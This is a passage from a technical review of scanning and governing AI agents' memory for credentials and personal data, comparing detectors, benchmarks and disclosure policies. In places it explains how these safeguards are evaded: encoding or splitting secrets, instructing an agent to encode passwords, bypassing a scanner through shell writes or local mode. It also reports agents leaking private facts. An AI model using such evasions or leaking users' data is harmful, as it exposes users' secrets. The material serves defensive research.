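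Quarantine suits doubtful cases, but only if somebody reviews them. The quarantined items also need their own strict access rules, because together they form a collection of the most sensitive things the scanner has found.

### What to block, never infer or allow

Before writing rules, an operator has to decide which data belongs in memory at all. Microsoft offers a three-way division as an example.

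| Rule | Data |
|---|---|
| Block | Payment details, government ID numbers, API keys and other credentials, and text that matches a known attack |
| Never infer | Health, race, religion, politics and similar attributes, which the agent may store only if the user states them |
| Allow with standard safeguards | Preferences, tasks and context, for the purposes of the service |

Under this division, the note could keep Maria Lopez's name but not the key or card number. That seems better than redacting all three, because the name makes the note useful to a colleague.

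The middle rule is the hardest for a scanner to enforce. An agent may store "Cam has a shellfish allergy" if Cam said so, but not if it guessed this from Cam's avoidance of shellfish. The two notes can be worded identically, so a detector that reads only the text can't distinguish them. The software has to record each item's source when saving it, and Microsoft recommends labelling every entry with its source, identity, time and model version.

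### Alerts that don't repeat the secret

A scanner's alert can expose the secret it found. If the error returned to the agent quotes a password, the password enters the agent's context and may end up in a summary or a log. In a sample from DevOps Daily, the established scanner Gitleaks stops a programmer from saving a key but prints the whole key twice. Gitleaks has an option to redact secrets from its logs and screen output, which anyone connecting it to an agent should turn on.

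A safer design keeps the matched value inside the scanner. According to mnemos' *security* (2026), which documents an open-source memory tool for agents, the agent learns only the name of the rule that matched, such as "aws-access-key-id". That is enough for the agent to find the problem in its own draft. The program keeps the matching text in a field that outside code can't read.

Operators can also log detections without recording the detected value. AWS recommends logging the type of data, the action taken and the destination, and raising an alarm if detections increase. A sudden rise could mean that an attacker is manipulating the agent into revealing data.

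### NemoClaw's memory scanner

NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs agents inside a restricted environment, has such a scanner. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* describes a plugin for OpenClaw that inspects the agent's tool calls before they run. When the agent uses a tool to write or edit a memory file, the plugin checks the text against 14 patterns for API keys, tokens, private keys and similar secrets. If any match, the plugin blocks the write and sends the agent an error listing the patterns found. The scanner is on by default, and users have no setting to change it.

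To decide whether a file counts as memory, the plugin checks its path in three ways:

- It covers OpenClaw's folders for memory, workspaces, agents, skills, hooks and credentials, along with OpenClaw's main settings file and NemoClaw's own folder.
- It covers five file names wherever they occur: IDENTITY.md, MEMORY.md, SOUL.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md.
- It covers shortened paths that begin with the names of the OpenClaw, NemoClaw or memory folders, and the daily memory files, for cases where the software can't work out the full path.

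The second check is useful because an agent may keep its MEMORY.md in a project folder that no list of directories would include. The scanner would not examine a file called notes.txt in the same folder, even if it contained a secret.

The plugin also checks only tool calls that write files, so it doesn't intercept a shell command that sends a password straight into MEMORY.md. It doesn't run at all when someone starts OpenClaw in local mode, which bypasses NemoClaw's gateway. A later sweep of the disk could find what the scanner misses in both cases. The sweep would need other patterns to find personal data such as Maria Lopez's name and card number, since NVIDIA describes the existing 14 as patterns for secrets.

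Hermes, another agent that NemoClaw supports, doesn't use the plugin. NVIDIA tells Hermes users to keep secrets in environment variables or in OpenShell, the software that manages NemoClaw's connections, and to avoid writing them into the agent's files. A company that runs both agents therefore has an automatic check for only one of them.

### Storing a reference instead

An agent that deploys software needs a key, so removing the key from memory only helps if the agent can get it elsewhere. It can get the key from a secrets vault, a service that stores credentials and releases them to authorised programs. The memory item can then hold a reference, such as "use the key in the vault under deploy/hosting". Someone who steals the memory item learns that the account exists but can't log in to it. The reference also stays correct when the company replaces the key, whereas a stored copy would be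 out of date.

The AppWorld experiments by So and colleagues suggest that this hinders the agent little. The agents could look up the user's password through a separate service, much as they would in a vault. The experiments compared agents that had no memory with agents whose memory held only the user's own correct logins. DeepSeek's model completed 30 of 35 tasks without memory and 25 to 29 with it, depending on the wording. GPT-5.4 completed 20 without memory and 17 to 19 with it. Storing the passwords saved some lookups but didn't help the agents finish more tasks.

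An agent that reads a key from a vault can write it into its notes, so stored memory still needs scanning. NemoClaw avoids this problem for its language model keys by never giving them to the agent. The agent sends its requests to a gateway, which forwards them to the model provider using a credential held outside the agent's environment.

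## What pattern matching misses and what it wrongly flags

In June 2026, OWASP reported test results for Agent Memory Guard, its memory-screening program. The program's detectors caught 37 of 40 attacks (92.5% recall) and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples. They caught every planted instruction and every attempt to change a protected field, but missed 2 of the 12 sensitive-data samples (83% recall) and an oversized entry that fell just under the size limit.

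### Keys that change length

The two sensitive samples that got through were access keys slightly longer than the patterns allowed. One was a GitHub token with 37 characters after its "ghp_" prefix, where the pattern expects 36. The other was a Google key with 38 characters after "AIza", where the pattern expects 35. An exact-length pattern might look like this:

`\bghp_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}\b`

The `\b` at each end marks the edge of a word, so a 37th letter or digit prevents a match. Vaishnavi Gudur, who created the program, chose exact lengths to avoid flagging random strings of letters and digits. But the patterns go out of date when a provider lengthens its keys. Gudur planned looser patterns for a later version.

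Looser patterns seem better for keys with a distinctive prefix. Changing {36} to {36,} would accept 36 or more characters, and few harmless strings begin with "ghp_". However, today's GitHub tokens have 36 characters after that prefix, so the test sample is more like a future format or a typing error.

The test is also too small to give precise rates. With 12 sensitive samples, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 55% to 95%. The lack of false alarms is weak evidence too. If the program wrongly flags a share p of harmless notes, the chance that it flags none of 15 is (1 − p)¹⁵. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

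p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

A program that wrongly flags 18% of harmless notes would have a one in 20 chance of raising no false alarm in this test. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below about 1%, OWASP would need 299 harmless samples without a false alarm.

New providers create a similar gap, because a scanner has no pattern for their keys until somebody writes one. For example, GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, found 113,000 DeepSeek keys in public code in 2025 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). It added 105 provider-specific detectors that year, but it has seen keys for more than 1,270 providers. Eight of the ten fastest-growing types of leaked secret were for AI services, so the newest formats are often ones that agent builders use.

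### Secrets with no standard form

Many secrets have no prefix or fixed length for a pattern to match. GitGuardian's provider-specific detectors caught 55.4% of the secrets it found leaked in public code in 2025. Its generic detectors, which use entropy and context, caught the rest. These generic secrets can be just as dangerous, and they played a part in 35% of the critical incidents on its platform. The figures include only secrets that GitGuardian detected, so the true share without a standard form could be higher.

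An agent's notes often resemble workplace chat more than code. In GitGuardian's data on companies' internal leaks, 28% of incidents occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. GitGuardian rated 57% of these as critical, compared with 44% of incidents found only in code.

Entropy thresholds miss short secrets. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a generic token, "cjdmmh3", which scores 2.52 bits per character, below Truffle Security's suggested threshold of 3.0. A string of n characters can score at most log₂ n, so no seven-character secret can reach 3.0. At 3.5, the default in *SecretSifter* (2026), a scanner for web traffic, no string shorter than 12 characters can trigger an alert. Lowering the threshold would flag even more ordinary text, since names such as "Maria Lopez" already exceed 3.0.

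Nearby words can help identify a secret. *SecretSifter*, for example, has 52 rules that look for a provider's name close to the value. But a short note may leave those words out. mnemos uses its own patterns because the Gitleaks rules that depend on a file's context don't work on the bare strings agents save. If an agent writes "staging is on bluebird-77 now" and "bluebird-77" is a password, neither its form nor the words around it show that it is one.

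A language model may do better if it knows what the conversation was about, but this depends on where it sits in the process. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) used regular expressions to collect possible secrets and a fine-tuned model to decide which were real. It reached an F1 score of 0.985. F1 combines the two measures of a scanner:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

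This design discards false alarms well, but it can't find "bluebird-77" because the model checks only the strings that the regular expressions have already selected. To find the password, a model has to read the whole note. Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense* describes a competing product that uses a model this way to look for credentials in ordinary prose.

Testing whether keys work won't make up for what pattern matching misses, because many secrets can't be tested automatically. GitGuardian counted 1.3 million such secrets, and rated 17,000 of them critical and another 80,000 high risk.

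### Encoded, split and photographed values

A pattern compares characters exactly as they appear, so encoding a value hides it. In Base64, the AWS key ID from the note about Maria Lopez becomes:

`QUtJQUlPU0ZPRE5ON0VYQU1QTEU=`

The AWS pattern finds nothing because the "AKIA" prefix is gone. OWASP acknowledges that a secret can also go undetected if someone splits up its characters or replaces some with look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic А in place of a Latin A.

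The remedy is normalisation, which means converting text to a standard form before matching. Vectorize's product, for example, decodes Base64 before it looks for secrets. A scanner can also remove spaces from inside a value and replace look-alike letters. But decoding once misses a value that someone encoded twice. Removing spaces can repair a key split within one note, but not a key whose halves are stored in separate notes. It might also join two harmless numbers into something that looks like a card number.

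Some configuration files store credentials in Base64, so encoded secrets can enter memory even when no one is trying to hide them. An attacker could also tell an agent to encode a password before saving it. OWASP planned another test, using attacks that exploit knowledge of its published rules, so the 83% recall is a poor guide to how the program handles deliberate evasion.

A text scanner can't detect a password in a screenshot unless text-recognition software first converts the image to text. That software may misread the letter O as a zero, and the result may then fail to match an exact pattern or pass a checksum. If the agent writes the password in a note describing the screenshot, a scanner that checks notes as the agent saves them has another chance to catch it.

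### Names and addresses

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on 100 invented résumés. All four used regular expressions to find street addresses, ZIP codes and dates of birth, and could search for the applicant's name because the software already had it.

| Design | Personal data caught | Median time per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms |
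| Presidio, with named-entity recognition | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Presidio for names, regular expressions for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| Entity recognition alone for names, regular expressions for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms |

Regular expressions missed 100 of the 900 items, and all 100 were names of people the applicants had given as references. Scanning an agent's memory this way has the same weakness, because the software can search for its user's name but has no list of every relative or colleague the user might mention.

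The perfect scores are inflated because the résumés shared one layout and contained only five different reference names. In *Hardening x402* (2026), which tested filters for the data that agents attach to payments, entity recognition found 55% of names and regular expressions found none. Entity recognition did much better in running text than in web addresses or short labelled fields because it relies on grammar, which a note such as "owner: m.lopez" has little of.

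*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) found much lower scores. It combined ten datasets covering 48 types of data and tested eight published detectors, none of which reached an F1 of 0.14. Presidio came first, helped by its regular expressions, but it scored only 0.26 on people's names and zero on addresses. These results probably understate how useful the detectors are, because a detection counted only if its type and exact boundaries were right, and about a quarter of the items were financial terms that most of the detectors don't cover. Presidio also scored only 0.13 on email addresses, although *Hardening x402* found regular expressions nearly perfect on them, so the scoring may have rejected many detections good enough for redaction.

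### Other languages

In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) describe a detector built at Cisco. They adjusted it and the detectors they compared it with so that each wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of data. The table shows recall on card, social security and tax numbers in some of the languages tested.

| Language | Cisco's detector | NVIDIA's GLiNER |
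|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 66% |
| German | 99% | 62% |
| Hindi | 65% | 41% |
| Telugu | 65% | 51% |

A simple pattern can find digits in a Hindi sentence, but working out what they mean is harder because it requires understanding the words around them. In one case, GLiNER labelled an Indian income tax number as a bank routing code. An error like this matters if the scanner blocks tax numbers but only logs bank codes.

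Instructing a general language model to find personal data doesn't solve the problem. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o found 44% of personal data, entity recognition found 36%, and a hybrid system found 61%. GPT-4o is an old model, but Privacy Filter, a small model OpenAI released in April 2026 for masking personal data, also struggles outside English. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured Privacy Filter's F1 at 0.587 and found that addresses in other languages were the largest source of misses.

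All such figures depend on what the benchmark counts as personal data. One existing benchmark labels "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin relabelled the data to require supporting context. For the same predictions, their detector's recall on social security numbers was 92% under the new labels and 24% under the original ones.

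### Facts the agent has reworded

An agent's summariser can also hide sensitive information from a scanner. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) describes three levels of summarising, which store a user's raw words, key facts or a single sentence about the session. Suppose a summariser turns the note about hosting into "Maria pays for hosting with the card ending in 1111". Four digits don't match a card pattern, and the Luhn check needs the full number. A trained detector may still flag the sentence, since Hsu and Berlin's definition of a card number includes partial ones.

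Some summaries reveal sensitive facts without an identifier that a scanner could match. "Cam takes insulin before meals" reveals a medical condition, but entity recognition would probably label only the name. Scanning the original text before the system summarises it doesn't help if Cam used the same words. A scanner that checks one item at a time will also miss facts that someone could learn only by combining several harmless notes.

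*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on invented conversations between users and assistants, half in English and half in Chinese. The users revealed private information both directly and indirectly.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 34% | 40% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 65% | 4.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 79% | 32.87 |
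| MemPrivacy-4B, a small model trained for this task | 87% | 87% | 2.05 |

MemPrivacy-4B had an advantage because Chen and colleagues trained it on conversations of the same kind. The scores also depended on assigning each item the right type and sensitivity level, and Privacy Filter uses much coarser types. On a second dataset, closer to ordinary conversation, Privacy Filter's recall was 86% and GPT-5.2's was 89%.

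Newer models may do better. GPT-6 Astra scored 90.1% and Claude Opus 5 scored 89.9% on *PrivacyBench V2.5*, a test by the data-masking company Tonic.ai. These scores combine finding personal data with replacing it convincingly. Tonic.ai's own product came first with 95.3%.

### Counting the false alarms

Imagine a memory store with 100,000 items, of which 500 are sensitive. A scanner with 83% recall wrongly flags 1% of the harmless items.

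| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 415 | 85 | 500 |
| Harmless | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,410 | 98,590 | 100,000 |

Only 415 of the 1,410 alerts are correct, a precision of about 29%. Precision is this low even though the scanner handles 99% of harmless items correctly, because there are 199 harmless items for every sensitive one. In Agent Memory Guard's test, attacks outnumbered harmless samples, so its 100% precision can't be expected to carry over to a real store. If its true false-positive rate were 18%, the highest rate consistent with that test, it would raise 17,910 false alarms here and precision would be about 2%.

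A false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise precision to about 81%. But Hsu and Berlin applied their 0.1% limit to each type of data separately. A scanner looking for 12 types could have a total false-positive rate of 1.2% if each false positive fell on a different item, so the 1% in this example isn't too pessimistic.

Detectors flag many harmless strings as sensitive. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, dates caused 44.5% of Privacy Filter's false alarms. Yashwant and colleagues found that entity recognition labeled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person until they added a list of words to ignore. Entropy checks are especially prone to false alarms in code. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), which examined credentials in web applications, mentions false alarms from file names that contain hashes, images encoded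 as text, and scrambled library code. The 40-character version hashes in a coding agent's notes typically score about 3.7 bits per character, much like a real key.

A language model can review the alerts before anyone acts on them. At GPT-5.2's speed in the MemPrivacy test, reviewing all 1,410 would take under two hours. The review could raise precision considerably, but it would not find any of the 85 missed items and might discard a few correct alerts. GitGuardian uses a trained model to remove false alarms and accepts a small risk of filtering out ambiguous secrets.

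### What over-redaction does to an agent

After a false alarm, a warehouse assistant left with "pallet [PERSON]" in its memory no longer knows which equipment an employee can operate.

Even correct redaction can make an agent much less useful. Chen and colleagues asked three memory systems questions about past conversations after masking private information in different ways. They used MemPrivacy-4B to find the information each time. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

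| Method | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 65.4 | 68.6 | 38.6 |
| Placeholders that name the type, such as EMAIL_1 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 37.9 |
| Placeholders without a type, such as Mask_1 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 33.9 |
| Asterisks | 38.7 | 26.8 | 21.6 |

Part of the loss with asterisks was unavoidable, because some questions were about the private information itself. The conversations also contained far more private details than usual. On the dataset closer to ordinary conversation, asterisks reduced Mem0's score from 55.4 to 44.1.

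The placeholders that name the type did well partly because the user's device kept a list of the original values and restored them in the answer. That list needs as much protection as the original memory. The method also depends on accurate detection. Mem0's score fell to 32.2 when GPT-5.2 chose what to mask, even though the placeholders were of the same kind.

Placeholders can confuse an agent in smaller ways too. In Yashwant and colleagues' system, "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes PERSON_1 but "Andre" alone becomes PERSON_2, so a model might treat the two names as different people.

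Removing secrets lowers performance far less than removing personal data. When Chen and colleagues masked only passwords, keys and similar items, Mem0's score fell by 0.3 points. An operator can therefore tolerate some false alarms about secrets but should be more careful with names and addresses. *CAPID* (2026) suggests masking only the personal data that is irrelevant to the current question, which preserved more useful answers than existing methods. But a scanner that runs when the agent saves a note can't use this method, because no one has asked the question yet.

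### The case for patterns as a first layer

Gudur describes Agent Memory Guard's rules as "a first layer", to which teams facing greater threats can add other detectors. Adding detectors is a fair answer to many of the misses above, since patterns do very well on the data they suit. *Hardening x402* found that regular expressions had perfect precision and nearly perfect recall on email addresses, card numbers, social security numbers and international bank account numbers. Trained models can fail on such easy cases. In Hsu and Berlin's tests, GLiNER missed many internet addresses inside web links, although a simple pattern could find them.

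Patterns are also predictable. When Agent Memory Guard missed the 37-character token, its developer could identify the exact cause and the number to change. *SecretSifter* lets a model sort real findings from false alarms but leaves the final severity rating to fixed rules, so the rating doesn't vary with the model's output.

Agent Memory Guard's median check takes 59 microseconds, but a slower scanner would barely delay an agent that is already waiting for a language model. Yashwant and colleagues measured a median of 9.1 seconds for a model call, and their fastest design with entity recognition added only 0.15% to that. Speed matters more when scanning an existing store. At the speeds Yashwant and colleagues measured, scanning 100,000 items one at a time would take about 20 seconds with regular expressions and 22 minutes with entity recognition. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's speed in the MemPrivacy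 test, it would take 38 days.

Many organisations have no second layer, which weakens the "first layer" defence. According to *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, from the security training institute SANS, most detection in companies' data-loss tools relies on regular expressions or keywords. In an agent test listed in Wizwand's *Sensitive Content Propagation Exposure on CPPB Agent Pipeline*, regular expressions alone reduced a score for sensitive content reaching memory from 100 to 61.4, while general de-identification software reduced it to 13.6.

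Which errors the second layer reduces depends on how the operator adds it. If patterns and a trained model both scan every note, and the software redacts whatever either one finds, it will miss less but raise more false alarms. If the model checks only what the patterns have flagged, it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the patterns missed. The first arrangement suits secrets, where a miss can be serious and an unnecessary redaction does little harm. The second doesn't work for names, because patterns flag almost none of them. The model has to read every note to find names, and the operator has to consider the agent's usefulness when setting the model's threshold.

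## The case for judging sensitivity when memory is used

A scanner has to classify information as sensitive or not before anyone knows how an agent will use it. If it removes Cam's diabetes diagnosis from memory, the agent can't pass it on to a new doctor, but if it leaves the diagnosis in, the agent may mention it to Cam's employer. The fourth view is that no label chosen at storage is right for both cases, so the system should judge what to disclose each time it uses a memory.

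*ConMem* (2026) shows how hard the decision is at storage, even when a system simulates future requests and estimates whether a memory would help or harm the reply to each. The system correctly classified 75% of 1,079 memories from synthetic chatbot conversations, better than the methods it was compared with. But its balanced accuracy, which gives appropriate and inappropriate memories equal weight, was only 64%, and guessing would score 50%.

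### Five parts of an information flow

The theory behind this view is contextual integrity, which the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In this theory, each social setting has its own norms about how information should flow, and a flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where someone shared the information. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) lists five parameters that specify these norms. The table applies them to Cam's diagnosis.

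| Parameter | A proper flow | A change that could make it improper |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, the person the information is about | Cam | A friend who told Cam in confidence |
| Sender | Cam's agent, at Cam's request | A pharmacy's marketing department |
| Recipient | Cam's doctor | Cam's employer |
| Information type | A diabetes diagnosis | Details of Cam's divorce |
| Transmission principle, the terms on which the information moves | In confidence, for treatment | For sale to advertisers |

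*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that changing any one of the five can change what people expect. Knowing the recipient isn't enough to decide whether sharing is proper. Telling the employer is improper if the agent is only arranging a meeting, but may be proper if Cam has asked it to request breaks for insulin injections.

The terms on which information is shared can matter more to people than who receives it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a study of 300 ChatGPT users, whose judgements depended more on safeguards such as anonymisation than on how trustworthy the recipient was. An access rule that lists only permitted readers omits these terms.

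A user's consent to storing a fact doesn't make every later use of it appropriate. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a user who volunteers a fact, and may even have turned memory on, but whose assistant later uses it when drafting an email to a colleague. The paper argues that systems should preserve and enforce the limits of the setting in which the fact was shared, instead of retrieving by relevance alone. To do that, a memory item such as "Cam has diabetes" must also include who told the agent and for what purpose, which summaries often drop.

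### Harmless records that reveal a secret together

Some sensitive facts can be inferred only by combining records. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment and, in another session, mentions the programme code for the booking. A public directory entry that comes up later identifies the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each record is harmless alone, but together they show that the user is attending counselling at that clinic on that date. If the user then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counselling, although the list doesn't require it.

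A scanner that reads one record at a time can't detect this, because no single record contains the secret. Scanning combinations would be impractical, since a store of 1,000 items has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million sets of three. The system may also save the date before it receives the directory entry that makes the date revealing.

MemJoin, the benchmark Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, has 288 synthetic cases of this kind. In each case, the facts that link a person to a sensitive service or attribute, a site and a date are spread across several sessions. Three language models checked every case. All three had to agree that no single session established the link, and at least two had to recover it from the full history.

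Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order. For an ordinary task that didn't require the secret, each system retrieved up to five items, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, wrote the reply. The model was instructed not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. It tried each task three times, and a case counted as a disclosure if at least two replies stated the service, site and date and tied them to the right person.

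| What the model received | Trials in which all three details reached it | Cases disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0% | 0% |
| LangMem | 60.2% | 5.9% |
| MemoryBank | 98.4% | 8.7% |
| Mem0 | 64.8% | 9.4% |
| SimpleMem | 81.5% | 9.4% |
| MemGPT | 100% | 11.1% |
| A-Mem | 100% | 13.9% |
| Full history | 100% | 22.9% |

LangMem's low rate mostly reflects missing information. When all three details reached the model, it stated the secret in 13.8% of replies with LangMem and 14.4% with A-Mem. Memory systems can also make a secret easier to state. In 15 of the 40 cases where a model disclosed the secret with A-Mem, the same model had not disclosed it when it read the full history.

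In another test of the clues that connect records, the researchers replaced names and identifiers shared between records with labels that differed each time. They compared 207 cases in which the service, site and date stayed visible before and after the change. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, and from 25.6% to 8.7% when the model received the whole history as separate items. Disclosure therefore depended on the links between records as well as the details in them, and a check for sensitive details would have found no difference between the two versions.

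Yang and colleagues also tried five ways of preventing disclosure. The table gives the results for A-Mem.

| Method | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.9% → 13.2% | 20.2% → 20.2% |
| Masking personal details in each record | 13.9% → 0% | 20.2% → 5.2% |
| Removing connecting clues | 13.9% → 5.6% | 20.2% → 19.2% |
| Retrieving one record only | 13.9% → 0% | 20.1% → 13.2% |
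| Filtering the finished reply | 13.9% → 0% | 20.1% → 27.8% |

The second row partly supports scanning. A scanner can prevent this kind of disclosure without recognising the secret, but only by masking so much that the agent completes about a quarter as many tasks. Filtering the reply worked much better. However, the filter was a separate model that was given a description of what each task permitted, and a real system would need a source for that description. Most of the rise in completed tasks came from tasks that required the reply to leave out unrelated personal details.

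The main limitation is that the models writing the replies were small, with 3 to 31 billion parameters. Across 12 combinations of model and settings, disclosure ranged from 0.7% to 20.1% and did not fall steadily as model size increased. A frontier model might be better at withholding sensitive information, but also better at inferring it from the clues. Qwen3.5-9B completed at most about a fifth of the tasks, and nobody systematically checked the automatic grading against human judgement.

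### How an agent's replies fill its memory

What an agent says also affects what its memory later contains. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (October 2026) described how this happens in ordinary, friendly conversations. They simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes, such as age, income and health insurance, taken from a real US census survey record. Each user had 80 conversations with a support agent. Two versions of the agent stored a summary of every conversation, but only one could consult its memory of earlier conversations.

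The same model then tried to infer the user's attributes from all the summaries. Leakage was the share of attributes it got right, with lower weights for attributes that largely duplicate each other. Across four models, consulting memory raised average leakage from 53.3% to 59.3%. The increase is more informative than either percentage, because some attributes have only two possible values and are easy to guess.

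The increase came from a loop between the agent's memory and the user's replies. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, and in a later session the agent assumes the user does shift work. The user goes along with this and adds a detail, which enters the next summary. With memory, 38% of the agent's replies carried forward a value from an earlier session. Users affirmed 28% of the agent's statements and assumptions about them and left 66% uncorrected.

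Refusing to answer didn't stop the model from guessing users' attributes. In a version where users avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for insured users. After a refusal, the model's next guess was right for 41% of uninsured users, up from 27%, and for 71% of insured users, down from 90%. The refusal made the model more likely to assume that someone had no insurance.

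Kaneko and colleagues compared fixes at three points in the loop. The table shows results averaged over two open models, with quality scored out of five. Coherence measures how well a reply builds on earlier sessions.

| Version | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, anonymising what users say | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
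| Memory, anonymising summaries before storage | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Memory, telling the agent not to state or assume attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Anonymising the summaries leaked slightly less than instructing the agent, but it lost most of the coherence that memory had added, while the instruction kept most of it. This supports acting when memory is used, although the fix was a standing instruction rather than a fresh judgement about each fact. Anyone who copied the store would still get plenty of sensitive information, because the instruction didn't remove it.

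Simulated users may be more compliant than real ones, but in a pilot with eight people, all eight had more attributes first inferred while memory was on than while it was off. Seven had at least one attribute correctly inferred that they didn't remember stating.

### How well models judge the setting

An agent that judges what to disclose has to pick the few facts that suit a task from everything in its memory. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this before MemJoin, with all the facts stated outright. It used ten invented people with an average of 147 attributes each, and about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. A typical task needed about 7 attributes, and about 84 should have been left out of the message.

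GPT-5 supplied the labels by playing three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if all three always agreed. They then gave each tested model a person's memories and a task, and asked it five times to write a message. The violation score is the share of attributes that the model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have. Completeness is the average share of necessary attributes that it included.

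| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These scores count the worst outcome over many attempts, so even rare leaks add up. If a model has a probability p of revealing a fact on each of n independent occasions, the chance that it reveals the fact at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

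If the chance of a leak is 1% on each occasion, the chance of at least one leak over 40 occasions is about 33%. GPT-5's measured violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it did each task five times. It leaked different facts in response to identical prompts, so one test without a leak gives little assurance that the next run won't have one.

The models were better at choosing the right subject than the right details. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial details the office needed, but revealed 14% of those it didn't need. In other messages, models gave a divorce case number to a benefits coordinator and told an emergency room about a withheld bonus. Stricter privacy instructions reduced violations, but made GPT-5 leave out more of what the task needed. One Qwen model committed fewer violations when it reasoned before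 answering, and its answers were almost as complete.

These models are now more than a year old. GPT-5's result may be inflated, since it was tested against labels it had produced. The benchmark also leaves out every case on which the three personas disagreed, which a judge would find hardest. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) used a different benchmark for its main experiments because many of the memories in this one make sense only alongside others, and many labels are blank in the released data.

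Later tests have extended the question to agents at work. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues found violation rates from 15.8% to 50.9% among frontier models in simulated office tasks. PiSAs extended the tests to systems that serve several people. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. In one run, an agent sent someone all 12 items on a to-do list, including four the recipient shouldn't have received, such as notes about a plumber and a vet.

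*Capable but Careless* reports better results from instructions than CIMemories does. One of its prompts told agents to name the recipient and the norms that apply to them before writing. This made the agents more selective without making their work worse. An instruction to read and include only what the task directly required also reduced leaks, but it made the output less rich.

Training can make a model better or worse at judging what to disclose. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it volunteer private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a study's abstract reporting that reinforcement learning on only 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure. When the MemJoin researchers tried that study's trained model on their own cases,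 it disclosed less than the original model. However, it still disclosed some information and completed fewer of the tasks that depended on remembered content.

### Releasing an item only when the task needs it

The agent doing the task may be the wrong one to judge. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, published in November 2026, argue that an agent will use whatever helps it finish, and that text it reads along the way can manipulate it. They would give the decision to the memory system. Their governance layer, a wrapper around the store, works in three steps:

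1. The store retrieves the items that best match the request.
2. A language model compares each item with the task. It releases sensitive information only if the task clearly needs it, and withholds it when unsure.
3. The agent receives what remains. Withheld items stay in the store for later tasks.

Goel and colleagues tested this policy in MilaMem, their prototype memory system, on 729 tasks in which an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna had to write a message. They compared MilaMem with other memory systems, including HippoRAG 2, which retrieves passages through a knowledge graph. Coverage is the share of permitted details that the message included.

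| System | Tasks with a leak | Coverage | Helpful replies | Helpful with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2.9% | 26.5% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 68.9% | 84.6% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the policy | 31.8% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

Until Goel and colleagues added the policy, an agent with no memory produced more messages that were both helpful and leak-free than an agent with any of the memory systems (last column). The policy removed almost half of the leaks and lowered helpfulness by about five percentage points. With the policy, agents still leaked something in nearly a third of the tasks.

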